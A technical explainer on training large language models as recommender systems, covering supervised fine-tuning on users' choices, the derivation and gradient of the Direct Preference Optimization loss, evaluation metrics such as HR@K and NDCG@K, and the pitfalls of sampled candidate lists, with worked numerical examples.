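# Direct Preference Optimization after Supervised Fine-Tuning in Recommender Systems: How It Works and Where It Fails

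## Language models as recommenders and learning from comparisons

A recommender system selects a few items, such as films or products, from a large catalogue to show each user. Researchers have recently tried using large language models for this. The model reads a list of what someone has watched or bought and writes the name of another item to recommend. Without further training it does this badly, because its pretraining text contained almost no records of who clicked on what. In *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested whether an untuned Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters could pick the right item from a list of 21. It was correct 2 to 4% of the time on three datasets, slightly worse than random guessing, and fewer than half of its answers were valid. Researchers therefore train the model further, often with supervised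 fine-tuning (SFT) on the items that users chose, followed by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on comparisons between chosen items and others.

### From a history to a prompt

A sequential recommender takes one user's history in chronological order and predicts the next item. *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation* (Dallmann, Zoller and Hotho, 2021) formally defines the task as ranking the whole item set, given a sequence of past items, with the aim of placing the next item first. Early methods ignored the order of the history, so they could not distinguish someone who had just moved from musicals to crime films from someone who had moved the other way.

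To give this task to a language model, researchers write the user's history as text. *A Bi-Step Grounding Paradigm for Large Language Models in Recommendation Systems* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes a sample from its training data. The prompt lists the movies a user has watched, "Traffic (2000)", "Ocean's Eleven (2001)" and "Fargo (1996)", and asks for a new movie that the user will like. The target answer is "Crouching Tiger, Hidden Dragon (Wu hu zang long) (2000)". Many other films would be sensible suggestions after those three, but the only right answer in the training data is the film this user watched next.

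A model that writes freely can produce the title of a film that does not exist, such as Bao and colleagues' example, "Iron Man (Sichuan dialect)". They take the model's internal vector for its output and find the real items with the nearest vectors. In *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead block, at each step, any continuation that leads to no valid title. Chen and colleagues put a short list of candidates into the prompt and have the model choose from it.

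### Titles and semantic IDs

For about two decades, industrial recommenders usually identified items by arbitrary numbers. *IDs That Mean Something* (Li, Salah and colleagues, 2026) gives book #892 and movie #4200 as examples. These numbers allow exact lookup, but a system can't use them to apply what it learns about one book to a similar one. A title is more useful to a language model, which may have learned a good deal about *Fargo* before it processes any user's history.

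The main alternative to the title is a semantic ID, a short code made of special tokens that engineers add to the model's vocabulary. Rajput, Mehta and colleagues built such codes for Amazon products in *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (2023). A text encoder turns a product's title, price, brand and category into a vector of 768 numbers, and another network compresses it to 32. The system then finds the nearest of 256 reference vectors in a codebook and records its index. It subtracts that reference vector, codes the remainder with a second codebook, and repeats the step with a third. The three indices run from coarse to fine, so an item coded (10, 21, 35) should resemble one coded (10, 21, 40) more than one coded (10, 23, 32). Three codebooks of 256 entries allow about 16.8 million combinations, but similar products can still get the same three indices, and a fourth token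 then distinguishes them.

Semantic IDs are in commercial use. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretrained language model at YouTube that reads watch histories written in these codes, mixed with ordinary text, and generates the codes of videos to show. After fine-tuning, fewer than 5% of the generated codes correspond to no video. However, compressing items into codes loses detail. *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that coding substantially changes which other items count as most similar to a given item. A system that has to separate two nearly identical products depends most on this information.

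### The probability of a name

Whatever the naming scheme, the model produces a name one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or one element of a code. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of the whole name is the product of these:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

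Here x is the prompt, y is the item's name with its n tokens, and π is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers, which the literature on preference training calls a policy. Suppose that "Fargo (1996)" splits into three tokens and that the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95. The title then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.171. Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so training uses the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

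ln 0.171 = ln 0.2 + ln 0.9 + ln 0.95 ≈ −1.61 − 0.11 − 0.05 = −1.77

Nearly all of the uncertainty in this example is in the first token. *Improving LLM-based Recommendation with Self-Hard Negatives from Intermediate Layers* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the process to a search through the catalogue in which each token narrows down the possible items. Once the model has written the opening of *Fargo*, few other titles are possible.

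Preference training also needs a measure of how far one model's distribution lies from another's. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

The sum runs over all possible answers. For example, if a catalogue has two films, and model P gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while model Q gives each 0.5, then KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.8 · ln 1.6 + 0.2 · ln 0.4 ≈ 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The measure is not symmetric, and exchanging P and Q in this example gives 0.223. In preference training, P is the model being trained and Q is a frozen earlier copy of it. DPO starts from an objective that subtracts a multiple of KL(P ‖ Q) from the reward, which penalizes the model for moving away from that copy.

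### What a missing click means

Some services ask users for ratings, but most of the available data is implicit feedback, meaning logs of clicks, views and purchases. These logs contain only positive observations. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012) describes the remaining user–item pairs as a mixture of items the user does not want and items the user might well want but has not got to yet, which look the same in the log.

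A missing click is weak evidence that a user rejected an item, because users never see most of the items available. One of the Amazon datasets that Li, Zheng and colleagues use, on arts and crafts, has 45,142 users, 20,957 items and 390,832 interactions, so the average user has interacted with fewer than nine items. Researchers still need examples of items to rank lower, and they usually take them from the items a user has not interacted with. An item treated as rejected that the user would have liked is called a false negative.

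Rendle and colleagues also describe a problem with training a model to reproduce a table of users and items that has 1 for every interaction and 0 for everything else. The items that the model should later rank for a user are all marked 0, so a model flexible enough to fit the table perfectly would score them all at 0 and could not rank them. Such methods work only because other techniques, such as penalties on large parameters, stop the model from fitting its training data too closely.

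### Scoring a recommender

Tests commonly hold back the last item of each user's history and check where the model ranks it. The two main measures are hit rate (HR@K) and normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG@K). HR@K is the share of cases in which the right item appears among the top K. NDCG@K also gives more credit when the right item ranks higher. With one right item at rank r, the score is 1 / log₂(r + 1) if r is at most K, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model ranks the right item 1st, 3rd, 6th and 40th for four users.

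| Rank of the right item | HR@5 | NDCG@5 | HR@10 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.356 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.464 |

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many items the model had to rank. Full-catalogue ranking compares the right item with everything else in the dataset, while candidate ranking compares it with a short list. Chen and colleagues draw 20 random items that the user never interacted with, add the right one, and report only HR@1, because their model writes a single title and not a ranked list. One of their baselines, TALLRec, a language model fine-tuned on user histories, found the right item in 39 to 50% of cases. Li, Zheng and colleagues rank full catalogues of 9,923 to 20,957 items. In their tests on musical instruments, the fine-tuned model of Bao and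 colleagues placed the right item in its top ten in about 10% of cases. The datasets and methods differ, but much of that gap must come from the length of the list.

Short lists are popular because they take little computation. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) reports that one full test on the Rees46 dataset requires 887,369 recommendation lists over 172,756 items each, or about 153 billion scores. The same paper points out that recommenders rank everything in real life.

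A random short list rarely contains a strong competitor to the item being tested. Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, derive how a rank in the full catalogue translates into a rank in a random sample. By their formula, an item that a model ranks 100th out of 10,000 still comes first against 20 random others about 82% of the time, and an item ranked 500th does so about 36% of the time. The 99 items ranked above the 100th are presumably the closest to the user's taste, and the short list leaves out nearly all of them, so a model can do very well on such a test without making any fine distinctions.

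Short lists can even reverse the order of two systems. In a toy example by Krichene and Rendle, one recommender puts the right item at rank 100 in all five test cases, while another puts it at rank 2 once and at rank 212 or worse in the other four. On the full catalogue of 10,000 items, the first has an HR@10 of zero and the second 0.2. Against 99 random items, the first scores 1.0 and the second 0.57. Dallmann and colleagues compared four neural models on five datasets, and on every dataset the order of the models under sampling differed from their order under the full ranking. Sampling popular items more often did not fix this. According to *Negative Sampling in Recommendation* (2024), some studies of language models use harder lists, filled with items that classical recommenders retrieved. These items are stronger competitors, but the test is still not a full ranking.

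### Learning from comparisons

A log of clicks contains no scores, but it does support a weaker kind of statement: this user took A and, as far as anyone knows, did not take B. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model for data of this form in 1952. It gives every item a score s, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

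The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a score.

A model learns scores from observed comparisons by minimizing −ln σ(s_winner − s_loser), summed over all pairs. A pair's loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the winner leads by 3 and 3.05 when it trails by 3. The gradient with respect to the score gap has magnitude σ(s_loser − s_winner), which is close to 1 for a pair in badly wrong order and close to 0 for a pair that the model already separates well, so training mostly corrects misordered pairs.

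Recommender research adopted this form long before language models. Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), which Rendle and colleagues first published in 2009, works with triples of a user u, an item i that the user interacted with, and an item j that the user did not. It assumes that u prefers i to j. Between two items that the user has seen, or two that the user has not, it assumes nothing. The criterion to maximize is

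Σ ln σ(x_ui − x_uj) − λ‖Θ‖²

where x_ui is the model's score of item i for user u, Θ stands for the model's parameters, and the last term penalizes large ones. Any model that produces a score can go inside. In matrix factorization, for instance, each user and each item has a short vector and the score is their dot product. The number of triples is enormous (about 1.7 billion for a shop with 4,000 items and 426,612 recorded purchases), so the algorithm draws them at random and updates the model after each one.

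On a sample of Netflix data, matrix factorization with vectors of length 8 did about as well when trained with BPR as vectors of length 128 did with an older method that fitted zeros and ones. BPR also assumes less about a missing click than fitting zeros does, because it assumes only that the unclicked item j ranks below the clicked item i, not that j is worthless. False negatives are still a problem, since training pushes j down the ranking even if the user would have loved it.

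A further limit is that the criterion, as Rendle and colleagues show, is a smooth analogue of the AUC, the share of pairs that a model orders correctly. Krichene and Rendle note that moving the right item from place 101 to 100 raises the AUC as much as moving it from 2 to 1. Neither move changes HR@10, and only the second changes NDCG@10. Pairs with randomly drawn losers thus mostly teach a model to sort the catalogue roughly, with no special weight on the top of the list that users see.

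Chen and colleagues point out that the DPO loss is a special case of BPR. Both losses take the sigmoid of a difference between a chosen and a rejected item, but DPO replaces the score x_ui with a quantity computed from the probabilities that two language models assign to the item's title.

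## Supervised fine-tuning on the items users chose

Both language models start from a model trained with SFT. SFT trains on prompts and answers built from a log of users' past choices.

### From logs to training examples

A single user's history usually supplies several training examples. Bao and colleagues slide a window of 11 items along the history to train their system, BIGRec. The first ten items go into the prompt and the eleventh is the answer, so a user with 15 recorded interactions yields five examples. They split the data by date, so every choice the model has to predict in the test happened after the choices it was trained on.

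If the log contains ratings, researchers also have to decide which items count as chosen. A standard SFT baseline in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps items rated 3 or higher. *TALLRec* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) counts only ratings above 3 as likes, so a film rated 3 is a good answer under the first convention and a disliked item under the second. Both conventions treat ratings of 4 and 5 as the same training signal.

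### The loss

The loss for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right name:

L_SFT(x, y) = −ln π(y | x) = −Σ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of the name. In the earlier example, where *Fargo* had a probability of 0.171, the loss is 1.77. The model predicts each token given the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have generated different ones. Chen and colleagues compute the loss only on the name, so the model isn't trained to reproduce the prompt.

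Most of these projects freeze the original weights and train small matrices added to each layer, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). According to the TALLRec paper, this cuts the number of trained parameters to about one-thousandth. Chen and colleagues make at most five passes over the data and keep the version with the lowest loss on held-out examples. The loss function has hardly changed since 2023, and *Fine-grained Semantics Integration for Large Language Model-based Recommendation* (2026) still uses it for a recommender built on semantic IDs.

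### Matching the distribution of choices

Let p(y | x) be the share of users with history x who chose item y next. The average loss over these users is −Σ p(y | x) ln π(y | x), and it differs from a KL divergence only by a term without π in it:

KL(p ‖ π) = −Σ p(y | x) ln π(y | x) + Σ p(y | x) ln p(y | x)

The second sum depends only on the data, so minimizing the SFT loss also minimizes the forward KL divergence from the data to the model, where the model is the second argument.

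The order matters because the forward divergence is large when users chose something to which the model gives a very low probability. Suppose that, among users with the same history, 60% chose film A, 30% chose B and 10% chose C.

| Model | A | B | C | KL(p ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Nearly everything on A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

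The third model has the highest SFT loss, mainly because it gives a 1% probability to a film that 30% of users chose. Yet it ranks the most common choice first, while the second model does not rank the films. A lower SFT loss therefore does not always mean a better ranking.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPRec*, describe this behaviour as mass-covering and argue that it makes SFT less sensitive to subtle differences in preference. They also found that SFT left a slight bias towards popular items. In real logs, few users share the same ten-item history, so the data usually contain just one choice per prompt. To do well on new users, a model must treat similar histories alike, which pulls its predictions towards what similar users chose on average.

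### Four designs

TALLRec originally answered yes-or-no questions. One sample prompt lists *The Godfather* as liked and *Star Wars* as disliked, then asks whether the user will enjoy *Iron Man*. The answer is "No". BIGRec instead generates a title freely, then matches it to the nearest real item.

*LLaRA* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds information about behaviour to the item titles in the prompt. It takes the vector that a conventional recommender has learned for each item, converts it with a small network into a form the language model can read, and places it after the title. Training starts with titles alone and gradually brings in the vectors. On the MovieLens film dataset, LLaRA picked the right film from 21 candidates in 47% of cases, against 39% for TALLRec. However, the test set was only a tenth of the dataset's 943 sequences, so the gap amounts to about eight users.

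LC-Rec, introduced in *Adapting Large Language Models by Integrating Collaborative Semantics for Recommendation* (Zheng, Hou and colleagues, 2023), gives each item a semantic ID of four tokens. These tokens mean nothing to a pretrained model, so LC-Rec adds other training tasks to the usual next-item task, such as producing an item's ID from its title and its title from its ID. All of these tasks use the same token-by-token loss.

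### Keeping the output to real items

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, but only a few of them can continue a partly generated title from the catalogue. Tan and colleagues block the rest, a method called constrained decoding. Engineers store all the item names in a prefix tree, which records the tokens that can follow each beginning. If the only catalogue titles starting with "Iron Man" are *Iron Man 2* and *Iron Man 3*, the software sets the probability of every next token except "2" and "3" to zero. In *MSL*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) built such trees for four Amazon catalogues in under a second each. The largest catalogue had 22,948 items.

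To get a ranked list, researchers combine this with beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial names in parallel. Zheng and colleagues keep 20 at a time. The model can then rank items from the whole catalogue without a list of candidates in the prompt.

For models that generate text without restriction, Liao and colleagues report a valid ratio, the share of test cases in which the answer is one of the listed candidates. An invalid answer counts as a miss in HR@1. Restricting decoding to the candidates would give a valid ratio of 1 even if every recommendation were poor.

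### What the stage buys

In Chen and colleagues' tests on Goodreads book data, untuned Llama 2 had a valid ratio of 0.38 and an HR@1 of 0.02. A version of TALLRec adapted to pick from a list had a valid ratio of 0.96 and an HR@1 of 0.50.

Better formatting explains little of this improvement. When untuned Llama 2 gave a valid answer, it was right about 6% of the time, compared with 4.8% for a random pick from 21 books. TALLRec's valid answers were right 52% of the time. If fine-tuning had only taught Llama 2 to name a listed book, its HR@1 would have risen to about 0.06.

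Untuned Llama 2 is a weak baseline, though. In the same tests, GPT-4 without fine-tuning always gave a valid answer and was right 33% of the time. Caser, a conventional neural network trained on sequences of items, reached 42%, about 8 percentage points below the SFT model. Most of the competing items on the list were also easy to rule out.

In full-catalogue tests on Amazon video games, Bao and colleagues measured an HR@10 of 1.1% for BIGRec before tuning on recommendation data, 3.3% after 1,024 examples and 4.0% after the full training set of more than 100,000. About three quarters of the gain came from the first 1,024 examples. Bao and colleagues suspect that the model relies on what it learned about the items before this tuning and picks up little of the statistical information in the logs, such as which items are popular or tend to attract the same users. On films, conventional models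 trained on over seven million sequences had a higher HR@10 than BIGRec trained on 1,024, although BIGRec's first suggestion was correct more often.

### Does SFT ignore rejected items?

The probabilities at each step must add up to 1, so raising the probability of the correct token lowers the combined probability of the others, even though no training example labels an item as rejected. Chen and colleagues, however, argue that fine-tuning in this way does not consider negative items, and this is a common reason for adding a DPO stage.

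The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these logits and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is π − 1 for the right token and π for every other token, where π is that token's current probability. Each training step therefore pushes the right token's logit up and all the others down, with the strongest downward push on the most probable wrong tokens.

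For example, suppose that the first token of *Fargo* has a probability of 0.2, the first token of *Heat* has 0.3, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.5. If we could adjust the logits directly, one step of size 1 would raise *Fargo* to 0.38 and lower the other tokens' total only to 0.43. *Heat* would fall to 0.19, losing more than a third of its probability even though it doesn't appear in the training example.

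Real training changes weights that many tokens share, so it can also have the opposite effect and make rejected answers more likely. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small language model on the preferred replies in a set of chat comparisons. The log-probability of the rejected replies rose along with that of the preferred ones, and sometimes exceeded it. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a direct penalty for rejected replies. It probably also happens because the two kinds of reply resemble each other far more than they resemble other text the model could write, so both gain probability while unrelated text loses it. Something similar should happen early in recommendation training, when the model is still learning to write titles, but they did not test recommenders.

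Wang and colleagues examined this question for recommenders by splitting the SFT loss into two parts. At each step, let V be the total probability of all tokens that could continue a real item's name:

−ln π(right token) = −ln V − ln( π(right token) / V )

The first part rewards the model for staying within the catalogue, and the second for picking the right item within it. If the right token has a probability of 0.2 and V is 0.5, the loss is 1.61, of which 0.69 comes from the first part and 0.92 from the second. In training on Amazon toys and books, the first part dominated the gradient, and the second part fell more slowly than when the model was trained on it alone. The first part also penalizes titles that don't exist yet, such as "Iron Man 4", which a fan of the series might well want to see.

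Constrained decoding already keeps the output within the catalogue, so they dropped the first part. The table gives the resulting NDCG@10 for BIGRec on full catalogues.

| Training loss | Toys | Books | Clothing | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 0.0182 | 0.0137 | 0.0073 | 0.0220 |
| Standard SFT, tuned temperature | 0.0182 | 0.0146 | 0.0074 | 0.0248 |
| Second part only | 0.0171 | 0.0151 | 0.0097 | 0.0135 |
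| Second part only, adaptive temperature | 0.0288 | 0.0172 | 0.0120 | 0.0438 |

Dropping the first part helped on two datasets and hurt on the other two. With so few competing tokens left, the correct token often had a probability close to 1, and the gradient nearly vanished. Dividing the logits by a number above 1, called a temperature, evens out the probabilities and restores the gradient. The large gains appeared only with both changes together. Standard SFT does push down the real items that a user didn't choose, but these results suggest that it does so too weakly.

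The standard loss is also an upper bound on −ln NDCG if the model ranks items by their probabilities, as Wang and colleagues prove. The bound holds because an item's probability limits how low it can rank. With *Fargo* at 0.171, for example, at most four other titles can have a probability that high, so it ranks fifth or better. A probability of 0.001 only guarantees a place in the top 1,000. Since many different items could plausibly come next, the right one often has a low probability, and the guarantee is then of little use.

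Researchers can also make SFT penalize close competitors more heavily. Li and colleagues look for wrong tokens that the model's intermediate layers assign high probability to, and increase the penalty on them. But this method still works on one token at a time, and SFT has no term that compares whole items. Suppose the item a user chose has a probability of 0.10. The SFT loss is 2.30 whether a very similar item has a probability of 0.12, and so ranks above it, or only 0.01. A Bradley–Terry loss that used the two log-probabilities as scores would be 0.79 in the first case and 0.10 in the second.

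## The DPO loss and how it changes the model

DPO adds the comparison between whole items that SFT lacks. Each training example contains a prompt, a chosen item and a rejected item. The loss compares the ratio of the chosen item's probability to the rejected item's with the same ratio after SFT, and it falls as the current ratio rises. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived this loss from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older and more cumbersome way of training chatbots.

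### The objective behind DPO

RLHF also begins with an SFT model. Developers sample two answers to each prompt from this model and ask people which is better. They then train a second network, the reward model, to assign a score r(x, y) to each answer y to a prompt x. This network is often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the answer people preferred and y_l is the other.

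In the last phase, developers train the language model to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

The expectation E is over answers that the model π generates. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the SFT model, and β controls how strongly π is penalized for moving away from it. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards unusual answers on which the reward model is unreliable, or produce the same high-scoring answer every time.

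This phase takes a lot of computation. A model generates text by picking discrete tokens, so developers can't differentiate the expected reward directly. They usually use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that has the model write answers, scores them with the reward model, adjusts the weights and repeats. In a recommender, the answers would be item names, and the reward would measure how much a user with history x wants item y.

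### From the objective to the loss

Rafailov and colleagues avoid the last phase by solving the maximization on paper. For a single prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y | x) · [ r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. The reward can then move inside the logarithm, because r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β):

Σ π(y | x) · ln( π(y | x) / [ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ] )

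This would be a KL divergence if the terms in square brackets added up to 1 over all answers, which they generally don't. Their total is

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing the terms by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution, π*, and the quantity to minimize becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − ln Z(x). The policy π has no influence on Z(x). A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π* itself:

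π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimum multiplies each SFT probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the SFT model gives film A a probability of 0.10, film B 0.20 and all other films together 0.70. Let β be 1, and let the reward be 1 for A and 0 for everything else. The multiplied values are 0.272, 0.20 and 0.70. Their sum, Z, is 1.172, so the optimal probabilities are 0.232, 0.171 and 0.597.

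The formula is of little direct use, because nobody knows the reward and Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Even for a recommender that can name only real items, computing Z(x) would mean scoring the whole catalogue for each prompt. But the same equation can also be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β ln Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. For film A it is ln(0.232/0.10) = 0.84, and for film B it is ln(0.171/0.20) = −0.16. Adding ln Z, which is 0.16, to each gives the original rewards of 1 and 0.

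The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. The term β ln Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels, and comparing any two items doesn't require the sum Z(x). A's reward exceeds B's by 0.84 − (−0.16) = 1, the same as with the original rewards.

The last step is to put the model in training, π, in the place of π*, and to look for the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable. For one pair, this gives the DPO loss:

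L_DPO = −ln σ(m)

m = β ln( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β ln( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

Here m is the margin, the implicit reward of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one. Chen and colleagues use this loss with item titles as the answers. *DynamicPO* (2026), a more recent recommender method, still builds on it.

Dropping Z(x) changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy, because it shifts the reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, among reward functions that differ only by such shifts, exactly one has the form β ln(π/π_ref). The proof requires a reference model that gives every answer a nonzero probability.

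### Why DPO needs no reward model or sampling

DPO needs no separate reward model because the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's takes its place. Training the policy to fit the recorded preferences also trains this implicit reward. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes the policy and the reward as two views of the same object, since either one determines the other once the reference model and β are fixed.

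DPO also doesn't need to sample answers from the model during training. The RLHF objective averages over answers that the model generates, which change whenever the model changes, while the DPO loss averages over pairs in a fixed dataset. Each pair already contains both item names, so the model only has to compute how probable each one is, and ordinary gradient descent can minimize the loss.

The original experiments suggest that this shortcut does little harm on text tasks. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with several methods and settings, DPO reached the highest reward at every distance from the reference model, even against PPO runs with direct access to the classifier. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above human-written summaries about 61%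 of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting.

In the summarization data, people read two model-written summaries and picked one. A recommender's log doesn't record such comparisons, so the derivation applies only to the extent that pairs built from the log behave like real ones.

### When the model cannot represent the optimum

The derivation also assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers, as if it had a separate adjustable number for every combination of prompt and answer. Real language models share their weights across all prompts and answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when weights are shared in this way, DPO and RLHF can reach different policies, even with unlimited preference data that perfectly follow the Bradley–Terry model.

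Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single adjustable number θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where each answer has a probability of one third. Suppose almost all comparisons are between the first answer and the third. Their rewards differ by 1, so people prefer the first about 73% of the time. With β = 1, DPO matches this rate by raising θ to about 1.

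The probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The second answer, which has the highest reward, has lost most of its probability although hardly any of the comparisons involved it. The average reward has fallen from 2 to about 1.85. RLHF with the same model would have lowered θ instead, because its objective depends on the rewards of all three answers.

A recommender has millions of trainable weights and is much more flexible than this toy model. But it has to cover thousands of items for each of thousands of histories, and a change that helps one title can easily affect similar titles too. It is unclear how much this matters for recommendation, since Gopalan and colleagues tested small artificial problems and general language-model preference data. Their result does mean that the choice of which items to compare can affect the final ranking of items outside those comparisons.

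### One training step

Before DPO begins, engineers make two copies of the SFT model. They continue to train one, called the policy, and freeze the other, called the reference. *ξ-DPO* (2026) notes that the two normally start out identical. Keeping the reference loaded takes extra memory, but because it never changes, engineers can instead compute its scores once, before training, and store them.

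Each step then goes as follows:

1. The policy and the reference each compute the log-probability of the chosen title and of the rejected title, given the user's history. Each of these four numbers is a sum over the tokens of a title.
2. For each title, the program subtracts the reference's log-probability from the policy's and multiplies the result by β. This gives the two implicit rewards.
3. The rejected title's implicit reward is subtracted from the chosen title's to give the margin m, and the loss is −ln σ(m).
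4. The program averages the loss over a batch of pairs, computes its gradient and updates the policy's weights.

The loss itself takes four lines of code in Lambert's notes. Nothing in these steps requires the model to write out a recommendation.

Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.1 by default, or 0.5 for summarization. For recommendation, Chen and colleagues used batches of 128, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a β of 1, and trained for three passes over the data.

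### The gradient

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

∇L_DPO = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇ ln π(y_w | x) − ∇ ln π(y_l | x) ]

The gradient of the DPO loss follows from the chain rule. The derivative of −ln σ(m) with respect to the margin m is −σ(−m). The margin contains four log-probabilities, but the two from the frozen reference model have zero gradient. The reference model therefore affects the update only through the factor σ(−m), which weights the pair.

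The part in square brackets sets the direction of the update. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so each step raises the log-probability of the chosen title and lowers that of the rejected one. The first term is the update SFT would make on the chosen title, and the second is the SFT update on the rejected title with its sign reversed.

This subtraction cancels the updates to the logits of items outside the pair, whereas every SFT step also lowers the logits of competitors. If each title were a single token with its own logit, a DPO step would raise the chosen item's logit, lower the rejected item's by the same amount and leave all others unchanged. A strong competitor outside the pair would get no direct correction. Real titles share tokens and weights, so the scores of other items do change, but the loss doesn't control in which direction.

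The weight σ(−m) is the same as in the Bradley–Terry gradient, with the margin m in place of the score gap. It is 0.88 when m is −2, 0.5 when m is 0 and 0.05 when m is 3.

The weight shrinks DPO's updates as the margin grows, and Rafailov and colleagues found that some such weighting is essential. They tried a simpler method that raises the log-probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones without this weight. On Reddit summaries, the model trained this way repeated the word "when" over and over. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the simpler method can keep reducing its loss by making rejected answers ever less likely, even if this damages the rest of the model's output.

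Rafailov and colleagues describe the weight as higher when the reward estimate is wrong. This refers to the implicit reward, and it is tempting to read it as a statement about which item the model currently ranks higher. At the first step the policy equals the reference, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair that the SFT model orders correctly by a wide gap counts just as much as one that it has badly wrong. (Readers who check the derivation in the appendix of the original paper should know that it prints the two items in the wrong order inside the sigmoid. The version in the main text is correct.)

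### A worked example

Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives the chosen item a probability of 0.10 and the rejected item 0.20, so SFT has left the two in the wrong order. The table shows the loss at several points training might reach.

| Situation | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of DPO | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Gap has narrowed | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.526 | 0.464 | 0.37 |
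| Tied | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.693 | 0.405 | 0.33 |
| Tied at a lower level | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.405 | 0.33 |
| Order reversed | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.386 | 0.223 | 0.20 |

When both items reach a probability of 0.12, the chosen item's implicit reward is ln(0.12/0.10) = 0.182 and the rejected item's is ln(0.12/0.20) = −0.511. The margin is 0.693 in favour of the chosen item, and the loss has fallen by about two fifths, but the model only ranks the two items equally. Slightly earlier, when the chosen item was at 0.11 and the rejected item at 0.13, the loss had fallen by a third even though the rejected item still ranked higher.

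Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, make the reason visible by splitting the margin into a part that changes and a part that doesn't:

m = β ln( π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x) ) + β ln( π_ref(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) )

The first part is positive only if the current model ranks the chosen item above the rejected one. The second part stays fixed throughout training. In the example it is ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.693, so the margin turns positive long before the model ranks the chosen item higher.

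So no single loss value separates correctly ordered pairs from the rest. In this example, the loss has to fall below 0.405 for the model to rank the chosen item first. If the reference had given the chosen item 0.20 and the rejected one 0.10, any loss below 1.099 would have been enough, and the pair would have met that condition before DPO began. A falling average loss can therefore come largely from pairs that were already in the right order.

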